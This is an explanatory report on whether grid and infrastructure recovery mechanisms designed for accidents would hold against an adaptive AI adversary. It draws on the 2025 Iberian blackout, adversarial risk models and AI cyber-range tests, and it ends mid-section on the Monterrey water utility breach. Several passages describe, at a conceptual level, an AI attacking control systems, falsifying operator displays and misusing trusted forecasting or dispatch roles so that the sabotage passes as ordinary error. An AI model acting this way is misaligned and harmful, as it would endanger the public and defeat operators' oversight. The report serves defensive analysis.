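# Whether recovery mechanisms designed for accidents survive an adaptive AI adversary

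## How power grids and other infrastructure recover from accidents

A recovery mechanism is any device, rule or procedure that limits a failure or restores service after it. Power grids have many, from switches that cut off a damaged line in a fraction of a second to written plans for restarting a whole country's grid, and chemical plants and stock exchanges have their own. Engineers and regulators designed most of these mechanisms for storms, worn-out equipment and human error, which cannot study a defence and plan around it. An adaptive adversary, by contrast, observes the defence, predicts the recovery and changes its actions accordingly. It is not known whether today's mechanisms would hold against an AI system acting as such an adversary, and the answer may differ between mechanisms. The AI might pre-empt a mechanism (act before it can work), disable it (stop it working) or exploit it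 (use its operation to cause harm).

The electricity grid is a good place to begin because most other infrastructure stops without it and grid engineers investigate their accidents in unusual detail.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When customers draw more than the stations produce, the missing energy comes from the heavy rotors spinning inside the generators, and the rotors slow down. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe is normally 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The frequency falls below 50 Hz when the grid is short of power and rises above it when the grid has too much.

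How fast a grid's frequency changes depends on its inertia, the energy stored in spinning rotors. Engineers express inertia in seconds as H, the stored energy divided by the machines' rated power. If generation suddenly falls short by a fraction p of that rated power, the frequency initially drops by roughly 50 × p / (2H) hertz per second. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an estimate for H of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. With an H of 2.4 seconds, a 10% shortfall and no help from neighbouring countries, the frequency would fall by about 1 Hz per second. Continental European grids normally run at 50 Hz and begin automatically disconnecting customers at 49 Hz, so disconnection would begin after about a second, far too soon for control room staff to intervene.

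Frequency is the same across a connected grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place. Operators control voltage mostly through reactive power, the part of the power flow that swings back and forth between equipment in every cycle and delivers no net energy. Equipment raises the local voltage by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. A long line carrying little current supplies reactive power, so to keep voltage from climbing, operators rely on generators that can absorb it and on shunt reactors, large coils built only to absorb reactive power.

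Operators also follow a planning rule known as N-1, which requires a grid with N elements in service (lines, transformers, generators) to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. After a loss, operators rearrange the flows until the grid meets the rule again. The rule is based on the low probability of a second failure before they finish. Suppose that two lines each fail at random once a year, and that operators need half an hour to readjust after a failure. The two lines will then fail within half an hour of each other about once in 8,800 years. Double failures do happen, because a real grid has many such pairs and storms take out neighbouring lines together. But the rule depends mainly on the assumption that failures are largely independent.

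### From the first relay to the restart

When a tree falls on a power line, the first device to respond is a protection relay, which detects the dangerous electrical condition and orders a circuit breaker to open and interrupt the current. This usually takes around a tenth of a second. The relay protects the equipment it monitors, but the current that the line was carrying moves to other lines. If those lines overload and their breakers open too, the result can be a cascade, which the North American grid regulator defines as "the uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" (quoted in Stockton 2026, *Weathering the Storm*). The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada was a cascade.

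Within seconds, if the frequency has fallen far enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers so that the remaining demand matches the remaining supply. This is called load shedding. Each block has its own frequency threshold, so a deeper fall cuts off more people. Operators can also shed load manually, normally after they have called up all spare generation, cut exports and asked neighbouring grids for power.

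The next line of defence is islanding, in which part of the grid separates electrically and runs on its own generation. Relays trigger the split when they detect that generators in two areas have fallen out of step, or an operator orders it. The separation keeps a disturbance from crossing the boundary, but the island can no longer draw power from neighbouring areas, so it has to disconnect some customers if it generates too little.

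Over the following minutes and hours, human operators take over. They open and close lines from control rooms, bring generators up or down, and send crews to look at damage. If the whole grid has lost power, they need a black start, which is a restart from generators that need no outside power. Most power stations can't start this way because their own pumps, fans and controls run on electricity. The National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption* describes the usual order of work in the United States. If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators work inward from the edge of the blacked-out area. If none does, black-start generators first supply nuclear plants, so that these can shut down safely, and then the other power stations and the pumping stations that keep gas pipelines under pressure. Operators reconnect customers a block at a time, because each block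 has to match the generation available at that moment. They often restore several separate islands of the grid and join them once their frequencies and voltages match. Restoration can take hours if there is little damage, or days or weeks after a hurricane.

Other infrastructure follows broadly the same sequence, with a fast automatic stop and then a slow restart controlled by people. A chemical plant shuts a process down when pressure or temperature passes a set limit, and staff inspect it before they restart it. A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall by a set percentage, which gives traders time to think.

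### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), call it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first driven by excessive voltage. Nobody attacked the grid, and Stockton lists the blackout among the cascades that happened without enemy "help".

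The trouble started with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. One lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with power swinging about every 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. Another, from 12:19 to 12:22, involved the whole continental grid, with power swinging about every five seconds. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol, and the oscillations died down. The operators reduced exports to France, changed the control mode of the direct-current link between the two countries and reconnected lines inside Spain, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026).

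The same measures were a correct response to the oscillations, but they unintentionally raised the voltage, because more lines were now sharing less power and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while voltages were low during the oscillations, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Reconnecting the rest required a human decision and manual switching. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) notes more generally that an action taken to damp oscillations can use up the margin against overvoltage.

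Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output dropped, so did their absorption, and the voltage rose. Relays then disconnected plants to protect them from the high voltage, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* give the following times for the last minute and a half.

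| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid is below 420 kV, with no notable oscillation |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units producing 208 megawatts (MW) drop out, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
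| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco opens |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the collapse is complete |

The Granada transformer tripped when its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, below even the stricter 420 kV limit that other European countries use. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that didn't match the rules, and that some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass. It found no single root cause. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, lists seven weaknesses, none of which would have brought the system down alone. N-1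 offers little protection in a case like this, because dozens of plants disconnected for the same reason.

Load shedding worked as designed but made no difference. It responds to falling frequency, which signals a shortage of generation, and here the frequency fell only after high voltage had already disconnected the plants. Disconnecting customers can in principle even add to an overvoltage, because it reduces the current on the lines. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with more inertia. The separation from France protected the French grid, which lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant, but the Iberian side had too little generation left to carry its load.

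Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, describes how Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco, then added black starts at certain plants. According to a timeline from SEP, the association of Polish electrical engineers, several Spanish hydroelectric stations began their black starts within the first hour, and the eastern part of the connection with France came back at 13:35. Portugal's recovery was harder because its only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. Its operator built two islands from its own black-start plants, one at 16:11 around a hydroelectric station and one at 17:26 around a gas plant, and got a first line from Spain at 18:36.

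Many attempts to build up islands of the Spanish grid from local generators failed. Power Magazine reports failures in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, which operators had to re-energise from neighbouring zones. Some black-start units were hard to start. Solar generation that no operator could control made small islands unstable, because it could return all at once and upset the balance between supply and demand. Voice communication failed at power stations and local distribution companies, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working.

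Portugal had its full transmission grid back at 00:22 the next morning, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain had its grid back at about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that 99.95% of demand was restored by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse.

Spain's competition regulator later inspected the restart at nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. It judged the recovery "swift and effective", according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process and that some of the stations in the plan were unavailable on the day, so operators used others. Full rehearsals are rare everywhere because a realistic one would require shutting down the grid. The panel's non-binding recommendations include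 realistic black-start tests every three years and 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

### Five assumptions

The restart in Spain and Portugal succeeded in less than a day despite many problems. It was helped by conditions that engineers normally take for granted when they write a recovery plan, but an adaptive adversary could attack any of these conditions.

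1. The fault does not depend on the recovery plan. Lightning strikes a line whether or not the operators have a spare. In Spain the response to the oscillations happened to raise the voltage, which was bad luck. An opponent who knew the protocol could have predicted it.

2. The fault stops once it has happened. By 12:34 the damage was done and nothing new was coming, so when an island failed in Galicia the operators could bring in power from next door without anyone interfering. A contested restart, in which the attack continues, would take that away.

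3. Instruments tell the truth. Spanish operators could not see most rooftop solar panels, which made their picture incomplete, but there is no sign that anyone had falsified the readings they did have. The National Academies note that assessing damage is considerably easier with monitoring systems intact than after a cyber attack that has degraded them.

4. Recovery tools fail only at their ordinary rate. A few black-start stations were out of action and others could stand in for them. Plans often assume, for example, that a particular line from a black-start generator to the next power station will be working. That is reasonable if such lines fail now and then for unrelated reasons, and much less so if someone has picked them out.

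5. Outside help and time are available. France and Morocco had power to send. American utilities have agreements to lend each other repair crews, who sometimes travel thousands of miles, and this works only if the lenders don't need the crews at home. Time matters in a more ordinary way as well: batteries and fuel for backup generators run down while the restart goes on, and a plan that works in 16 hours may not work in a week.

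## What changes when a failure can plan ahead

Engineers usually estimate how likely each component is to break, work out which combinations of breakages would defeat a recovery plan, and accept the plan if those combinations are rare enough. This suits storms and worn-out equipment. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) calls random failure "a poor paradigm in a world with intelligent adversaries", because an opponent looks for the combination that does the most damage, however rare it is among accidents. Two particular lines might fail together by chance once in 8,800 years, but an attacker can cut both in the same minute.

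Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can also react to the defender's risk estimates. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical case in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking skips the top two, since the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, since they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the likely one, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker read it. Another attacker might try whatever the defender rates most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even one from a random number generator.

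### Pre-empting, disabling and exploiting a recovery mechanism

After a grid loses a line, its operators may need half an hour to readjust. An attacker can pre-empt them by taking out a second line in the first minute, even if their procedure is sound and nobody interferes with it.

An attacker can disable a load-shedding relay by changing its 49 Hz threshold, and its owners may not notice until the frequency falls and the relay fails to act.

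An attacker could also exploit the same relay. If the relay receives a false reading of 48.9 Hz, it disconnects its customers as designed, and the attacker has caused a power cut without touching a generator or a line.

The three kinds of attack need different remedies, and the remedies can conflict. A faster response helps against pre-emption, and regular tests can expose a relay that somebody has disabled. But a relay that an attacker can exploit will pass every test, because it works as designed. Making it faster or more sensitive may make it easier to exploit, since a shorter false signal will set it off.

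### The defender-attacker-defender model

Brown and colleagues, who worked at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wrote the contest between defender and attacker as an optimisation problem with three moves:

min over w of [ max over x of [ min over y of c·y ] ]

In the innermost step, the recovery, operators decide how to run whatever still works after an attack. Their choice, y, sets how much each generator produces, how much power each line carries, and which customers go without. The vector c assigns a cost to each of these, including a penalty for undelivered power, and the operators choose y to minimize the total cost, c·y.

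The middle choice, x, is the attacker's list of targets, and the attacker's resources limit its length. The attacker picks the list that makes the operators' best response as costly as possible. The outermost choice, w, is the list of assets that the defender protects in advance within a budget. The defender picks w knowing that the attacker will see it and plan around it.

The model assumes the attacker perfectly understands the grid and how operators will respond. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent because a less informed attacker can do no more damage. The assumption may also be close to the truth. They had teams of military officers plan attacks on real infrastructure using only public sources, which often contained everything the teams needed.

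A test of the full model used a standard grid with 48 nodes and 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, which at the model's penalty of $1,000 per megawatt-hour means about 915 MW of unserved demand. The best plan protected only two of the four lines in that attack and held the loss to $421,028 an hour. The attacker didn't choose the two that stayed exposed, presumably because they mattered mainly in combination with the lines that were now protected. The more obvious plan was to protect all four and spend the rest of the budget wherever it helped most. The attacker then switched to other lines and caused a loss of $538,192 an hour, 28% more than under the best plan.

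The innermost step is the most questionable part of the model for a study of recovery, because it assumes that operators know exactly what has failed and can use every remaining control perfectly. An attacker who cuts off the control room's view of the grid takes away many of the operators' options without damaging any lines, but the 2006 examples only let the attacker remove equipment. The attacker also moves just once. In a contested restart, attacker and operators would keep taking turns, and each extra turn makes the problem harder. In 2006, even the three-move version was too hard to solve for a grid of realistic size.

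The limit on the attacker's resources must also be chosen carefully. Brown and colleagues suggest that ten simultaneous attacks on substations might be a conservative assumption for one region. That sounds reasonable for people who have to travel to each site, but a flaw in widely used software might give an attacker access to many more sites with no extra effort.

### Spending against chance and against an opponent

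The best way to spend a limited budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an opponent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both problems for cases where each extra unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. Against chance, the defender should concentrate the budget on the sites where it reduces damage most. Against an opponent, the defender should spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site is worst off. Both strategies differ from the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion.

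A small example with invented numbers shows why. The loss would be 100 if a northern substation failed and 80 if a southern one failed. The defender has 60 units of protection to allocate, and each unit cuts the loss at its site by one. One storm will hit either the north, with a 60% chance, or the south, with a 40% chance.

| Spending (north / south) | Average loss from the storm | Loss from an opponent who picks the worse site |
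|---|---|---|
| 60 / 0 | 56 | 80 |
| 40 / 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 33 / 27, in proportion to the possible loss | 61 | 67 |

Putting all the money in the north is best against the storm, but an opponent would then attack the south. Splitting it 40 to 20 increases the loss in an average storm by 4 and reduces the loss in an attack by 20, so it is the better plan if an attack is more than about a fifth as likely as a storm. Zhuang and Bier (2007) propose a formal model for balancing the two threats. They note that "all-hazards" planning, which looks for protections that work in every kind of emergency, does not explicitly consider how an attacker will respond.

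Many American risk assessments have used a simpler method, which multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm if it does (consequence). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations between them, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that the scores cannot show how best to allocate a budget. Adding fails, for example, when two substations back each other up. Losing either one does little harm but losing both is a disaster, so the sum of their small scores understates the risk.

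Correlation between threat and vulnerability matters most when the attacker can wait. For example, a backup might be out for maintenance one day in ten, so that a failure of the main unit costs $100 million on those days and nothing on others. If the main unit fails at random once in ten years on average, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $1 million a year. An attacker who strikes just as often but always waits for a maintenance day raises the expected loss to $10 million a year. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability would still give $1 million.

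The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) came to a similar view. It found the formula well suited to floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, for which analysts have long records and can check their models against real events. It judged the formula "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that changes one of the three factors also changes the others.

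Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, calling expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell told his critics that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attacker has, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim. They seem to be right on both points, though Ezell's worry about scale still has some force, given how hard the three-move model was to solve. The model also does not determine how likely an attack is, so a defender who relied on it alone could spend heavily against a threat that never comes.

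Brown and Cox's main counterexample concerns an attacker who can investigate before choosing. Attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and a success would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. B is more likely to work, so under the formula, the defender should defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while the lighter defence against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker can learn very little in advance, defending only against B is better. The best defence can therefore depend on how much reconnaissance the attacker can do, even when the defender's estimates stay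 the same.

### Three backups with a shared cause

Recovery plans often rely on several backups, which are unlikely to all fail at once if they fail independently. For example, if three independent backups each fail with probability 0.1, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in a thousand emergencies.

Now suppose that 10% of each backup's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as the same faulty part or wrong setting. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Each backup then has a 0.09 probability of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 0.01 probability that the shared cause disables all three. The probability of losing everything is about 0.09³ + 0.01, or 0.0107, which is about eleven times the original figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth identical backup would only reduce the probability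 to 0.0101. If the failures were independent, it would reduce the probability to 0.0001.

An adversary may be able to trigger the shared cause instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. If it can do so with probability a, the probability of losing all the backups is at least a, however many there are and however reliable each one is. With a at 0.5, the three backups fail together at least half the time. To reduce the danger, designers have to lower a, either by keeping the adversary away from the shared cause or by using backups that have less in common. It is hard to judge from the backups' design how much less they have in common, so researchers have run experiments with separately written software to find out.

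### Choosing a restart route

Suppose operators restarting a dead grid have k routes for carrying power from a black-start generator to the next power station, and an attacker can block one of them. If the plan always uses the same route and the attacker knows it, the restart always fails. If the operators choose a route at random, with equal chances, the attacker guesses correctly one time in k, so with four routes the restart succeeds 75% of the time. When the routes are equally good, the operators can't improve on equal chances, because the attacker would block whichever route they favoured.

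If the attacker can see the choice before acting, the probability that recovery succeeds goes back to zero. The operators therefore have to choose late and keep the choice off any network the attacker might be reading. Some mechanisms give up this secrecy by design. Stock exchanges, for example, publish the price falls that trigger a trading halt.

Real routes are rarely equally good. Suppose one route works 90% of the time when nobody blocks it and the other works 50% of the time. If failures are accidental, operators should always use the better route. If an attacker can block one of them, operators do best by using the worse route about 64% of the time, which gives them a 32% chance of success whichever one the attacker blocks. Control room staff might reasonably be reluctant to follow a rule that favors the worse route. Adding a third route that works 90% of the time would raise the chance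 of success to 47%.

Brown and colleagues found a large benefit from secrecy in a model of border patrols near Yuma, Arizona. An infiltrator who knew about all the defences and chose the safest route had a 4% chance of being detected. Extra checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible, raised this to between 7% and 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues put little trust in the absolute numbers, and they expect that infiltrators would eventually catch on. Grid restarts are so rare that an attacker would have few chances to learn by watching them, and leaks are more likely to come from written plans and rehearsals.

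### Crashed computers and lying computers

When copies of a computer must agree on a decision, the number needed depends on how the failed ones behave. The group needs 2f+1 copies in total to tolerate f that crash, but 3f+1 to tolerate f that send false messages. To tolerate one failure, it needs three copies in the first case and four in the second.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied these thresholds for networks whose computers cannot rely on a known time limit for messages. In such a network, a silent computer may have crashed or may just be slow. If f of n computers can fail, the others cannot wait for more than n−f answers, because the rest may never arrive. If computers fail only by crashing, two separate groups could each conclude that the other has failed and make conflicting decisions. This cannot happen if every decision needs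 more than half of the computers, because any two majorities have a member in common. So n−f must be more than n/2, which means n must be more than 2f.

When f of the n computers haven't answered, they may all be honest but slow, and all f liars may be among the n−f that replied. That leaves only n−2f honest answers, which have to outnumber the f false ones, so n must be at least 3f+1.

Computer scientists call a failure Byzantine when the failed component can send false messages. The name comes from a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. One received "attack", but the other claims to have been told "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. If the messages carry no proof of who wrote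 them, loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

Unforgeable signatures would let the lieutenant ask for the original order. If messages always arrive within a known time, signatures make agreement possible with any number of liars. But when the time limit is unknown, *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* gives a minimum of 3f+1 participants even with signatures. An adversary who can delay messages may therefore undo much of the benefit of signing them.

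A simpler arrangement can work with fewer copies. If one trusted device reads three sensors and takes the middle value, a false reading from one sensor can't push the result outside the range of the two correct ones. The trusted device then becomes the obvious target. All of these thresholds also assume that the adversary controls no more than f copies. If the copies run the same software, a flaw that gives the adversary control of one may give it control of them all, and adding more copies won't help.

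### Random and targeted losses in a network

In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási published *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, an influential paper claiming that many networks easily survive random losses but fall apart under targeted ones. They compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had a similar number of links. The other was "scale-free", meaning that most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many.

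When the physicists removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average distance between the remaining nodes did not change, because most of the removed nodes had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, the distance doubled. After they had removed about 18% of the nodes this way, the network broke into small pieces. The more even network responded in much the same way to both kinds of removal. They also found the scale-free pattern in a map of the internet from the time. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no effect on distances, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled them.

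This may not apply to power grids, because electricity doesn't travel like a data packet. When a line fails, its current spreads over all the remaining paths according to their electrical properties, and it can overload equipment far from the fault. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters by simulating failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. They compared measures based only on the pattern of connections with a model that calculated power flows, disconnected overloaded lines and counted the load customers lost.

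Targeting still mattered. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. The last result contradicted an earlier, widely reported claim that attacks on lightly used nodes could do disproportionate damage.

However, the pattern of connections predicted individual blackouts poorly. Across all the simulations, the correlation between the size of a blackout and the number of generators cut off from the rest of the network was only 0.48, and many failures that barely affected the connections led to very large blackouts. The worst kind of attack also depended on the measure used. Attacking the nodes that lay on the largest number of shortest paths was worst when judged by the distance between nodes, while attacking the nodes carrying the most power was worst in the power-flow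 model.

Hines and colleagues' model approximates power flows and leaves out changes in voltage, so it could not reproduce a cascade driven by high voltage like the one in Spain. It supports the general claim that a planned attack does more harm than random failure, but it also gives defenders good reason not to rely on a connection map alone when choosing what to protect. Brown and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2006, arguing that a defence based on such a shortcut makes sense only if the system is very simple or the attacker happens to be using the same shortcut.

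## Whether an AI system could and would work against recovery

The attacker in the defender-attacker-defender model knows the grid thoroughly and never makes a mistake. A real AI system would know less, and what it could do would depend on the access it started with. It could attack from outside, with no more access than any other intruder, or it could already have a trusted job, such as forecasting demand, dispatching generators (deciding which ones run and at what output) or controlling a plant.

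An outside attacker often begins in a company's office network, where it may find maintenance schedules and even the restoration plan. It can't open a circuit breaker or change a relay's settings until it reaches the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment, and it has to get there before anyone notices and cuts it off.

A trusted AI already has access, and its job limits what it can do with it. A forecasting system receives data on demand, weather and the availability of generators but controls nothing. It could still cause a shortage if operators rely on its forecasts. If it forecast an evening peak of 28,500 MW and demand reached 30,000 MW, the operators could be 1,500 MW short, and the error might look like an ordinary bad forecast. A dispatch system could cause the same shortage directly by scheduling too little generation. An AI that plans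 maintenance chooses the days when backups are out of service, so it would not have to wait for such a day.

An outside attacker can also become an insider by taking control of a trusted AI, which gives it whatever access that AI has.

### AI in control systems today

The most detailed official guidance on trusted AI is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was one of nine agencies from seven countries that wrote it. It uses the Purdue model, which sorts an industrial company's systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

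Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they look for signs of failing equipment or make recommendations to operators. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network. So the systems best able to plan against a recovery are usually the furthest from the equipment. However, AI is sometimes used closer to direct control. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that help balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state, and manufacturers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. The guidance gives examples of these uses but no counts, so it doesn't show how many grid operators use AI this close to direct control.

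In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise operators to restrict active control by AI unless a person is involved, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They prefer arrangements that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI a standing connection back in. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

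A one-way data link stops an AI from sending commands, but it doesn't stop a person from acting on its bad advice. Human approval helps only if the person has another way to check, which is why the agencies suggest training staff to compare AI output with other sensors and with what they can see and feel. They also recommend switching back to non-AI systems when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. That should catch a model that becomes less accurate over time, but an adaptive adversary could stay above the threshold until a critical moment. The agencies' list of risks mostly covers AI that is wrong, hard to understand or manipulated by someone else, and doesn't include an AI with hidden aims of its own.

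### Tests of AI as an outside attacker

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that the failure revealed little about the model's industrial skills, because the model got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an ordinary office network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

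In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Cooling Tower was also an easy target, because AISI's cyber ranges at the time were small and undefended and the model began with access to the network. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so it could succeed with methods that would have got it caught in a real company.

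Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ran a more realistic industrial test in a Virginia laboratory, using a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the AI models met all eight of the firm's attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. An attacker that fast could strike again within the half hour that grid operators may need to readjust after losing a line.

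Two of the results bear directly on recovery. In one test, a model's first attempt to change the control room's displays had no effect. The model worked out why, tried again and succeeded, as an adaptive adversary would. It also found a single gateway with live connections to 14 control devices. From there it could have sent commands to the equipment while showing the operators false readings, leaving them unable to control the plant or see its true state.

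Some defences held, at least for a while. Firewalls and network divisions slowed the models, and a local setting on the equipment blocked one attempt to start a motor remotely. A person had to approve every use of a security flaw and every physical action. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary and reports that Booz Allen declined to name the two models.

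AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office and research network of a company with strong security controls. It contains no industrial equipment, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

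AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection but no security team, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Neither Astra model seems to have a published result on Cooling Tower. But the office network stopped Mythos Preview there in April, and Zero Energy suggests that newer models are much better at getting through that part.

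Newer models may not be much better at hiding than earlier ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Stealth matters a great deal for an attack on recovery because the attacker may need to stay hidden for weeks before the failure and keep its access afterwards.

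An attacker also has to plan, and the evidence that AI systems can do this is weaker. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models for plans to attack water and power systems and judged that roughly 90% of the plans from the three best commercial models were workable, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, and nobody carried any of the plans out.

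These tests measured whether a model could reach a target. None appears to have included operators trying to restore service while the model worked against them. In a real recovery, operators would be changing passwords, disconnecting networks and replacing equipment, and the attacker would have to keep its access through each round of changes. If it had an independent 70% chance of doing so in each of five rounds, it would still have access after all five about 17% of the time. Its odds would be better if it had several hidden ways back in, and worse if operators could shut it out everywhere at once.

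### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. The security firm Gambit found the attacker's files, and Dragos, an industrial security firm, analysed more than 350 of them.

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used commercial AI for much of the technical work. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and refined the attack software, including a 17,000-line program. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to find them. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the utility's control systems, identified it as a valuable target and tried many passwords on it. None worked,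 and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

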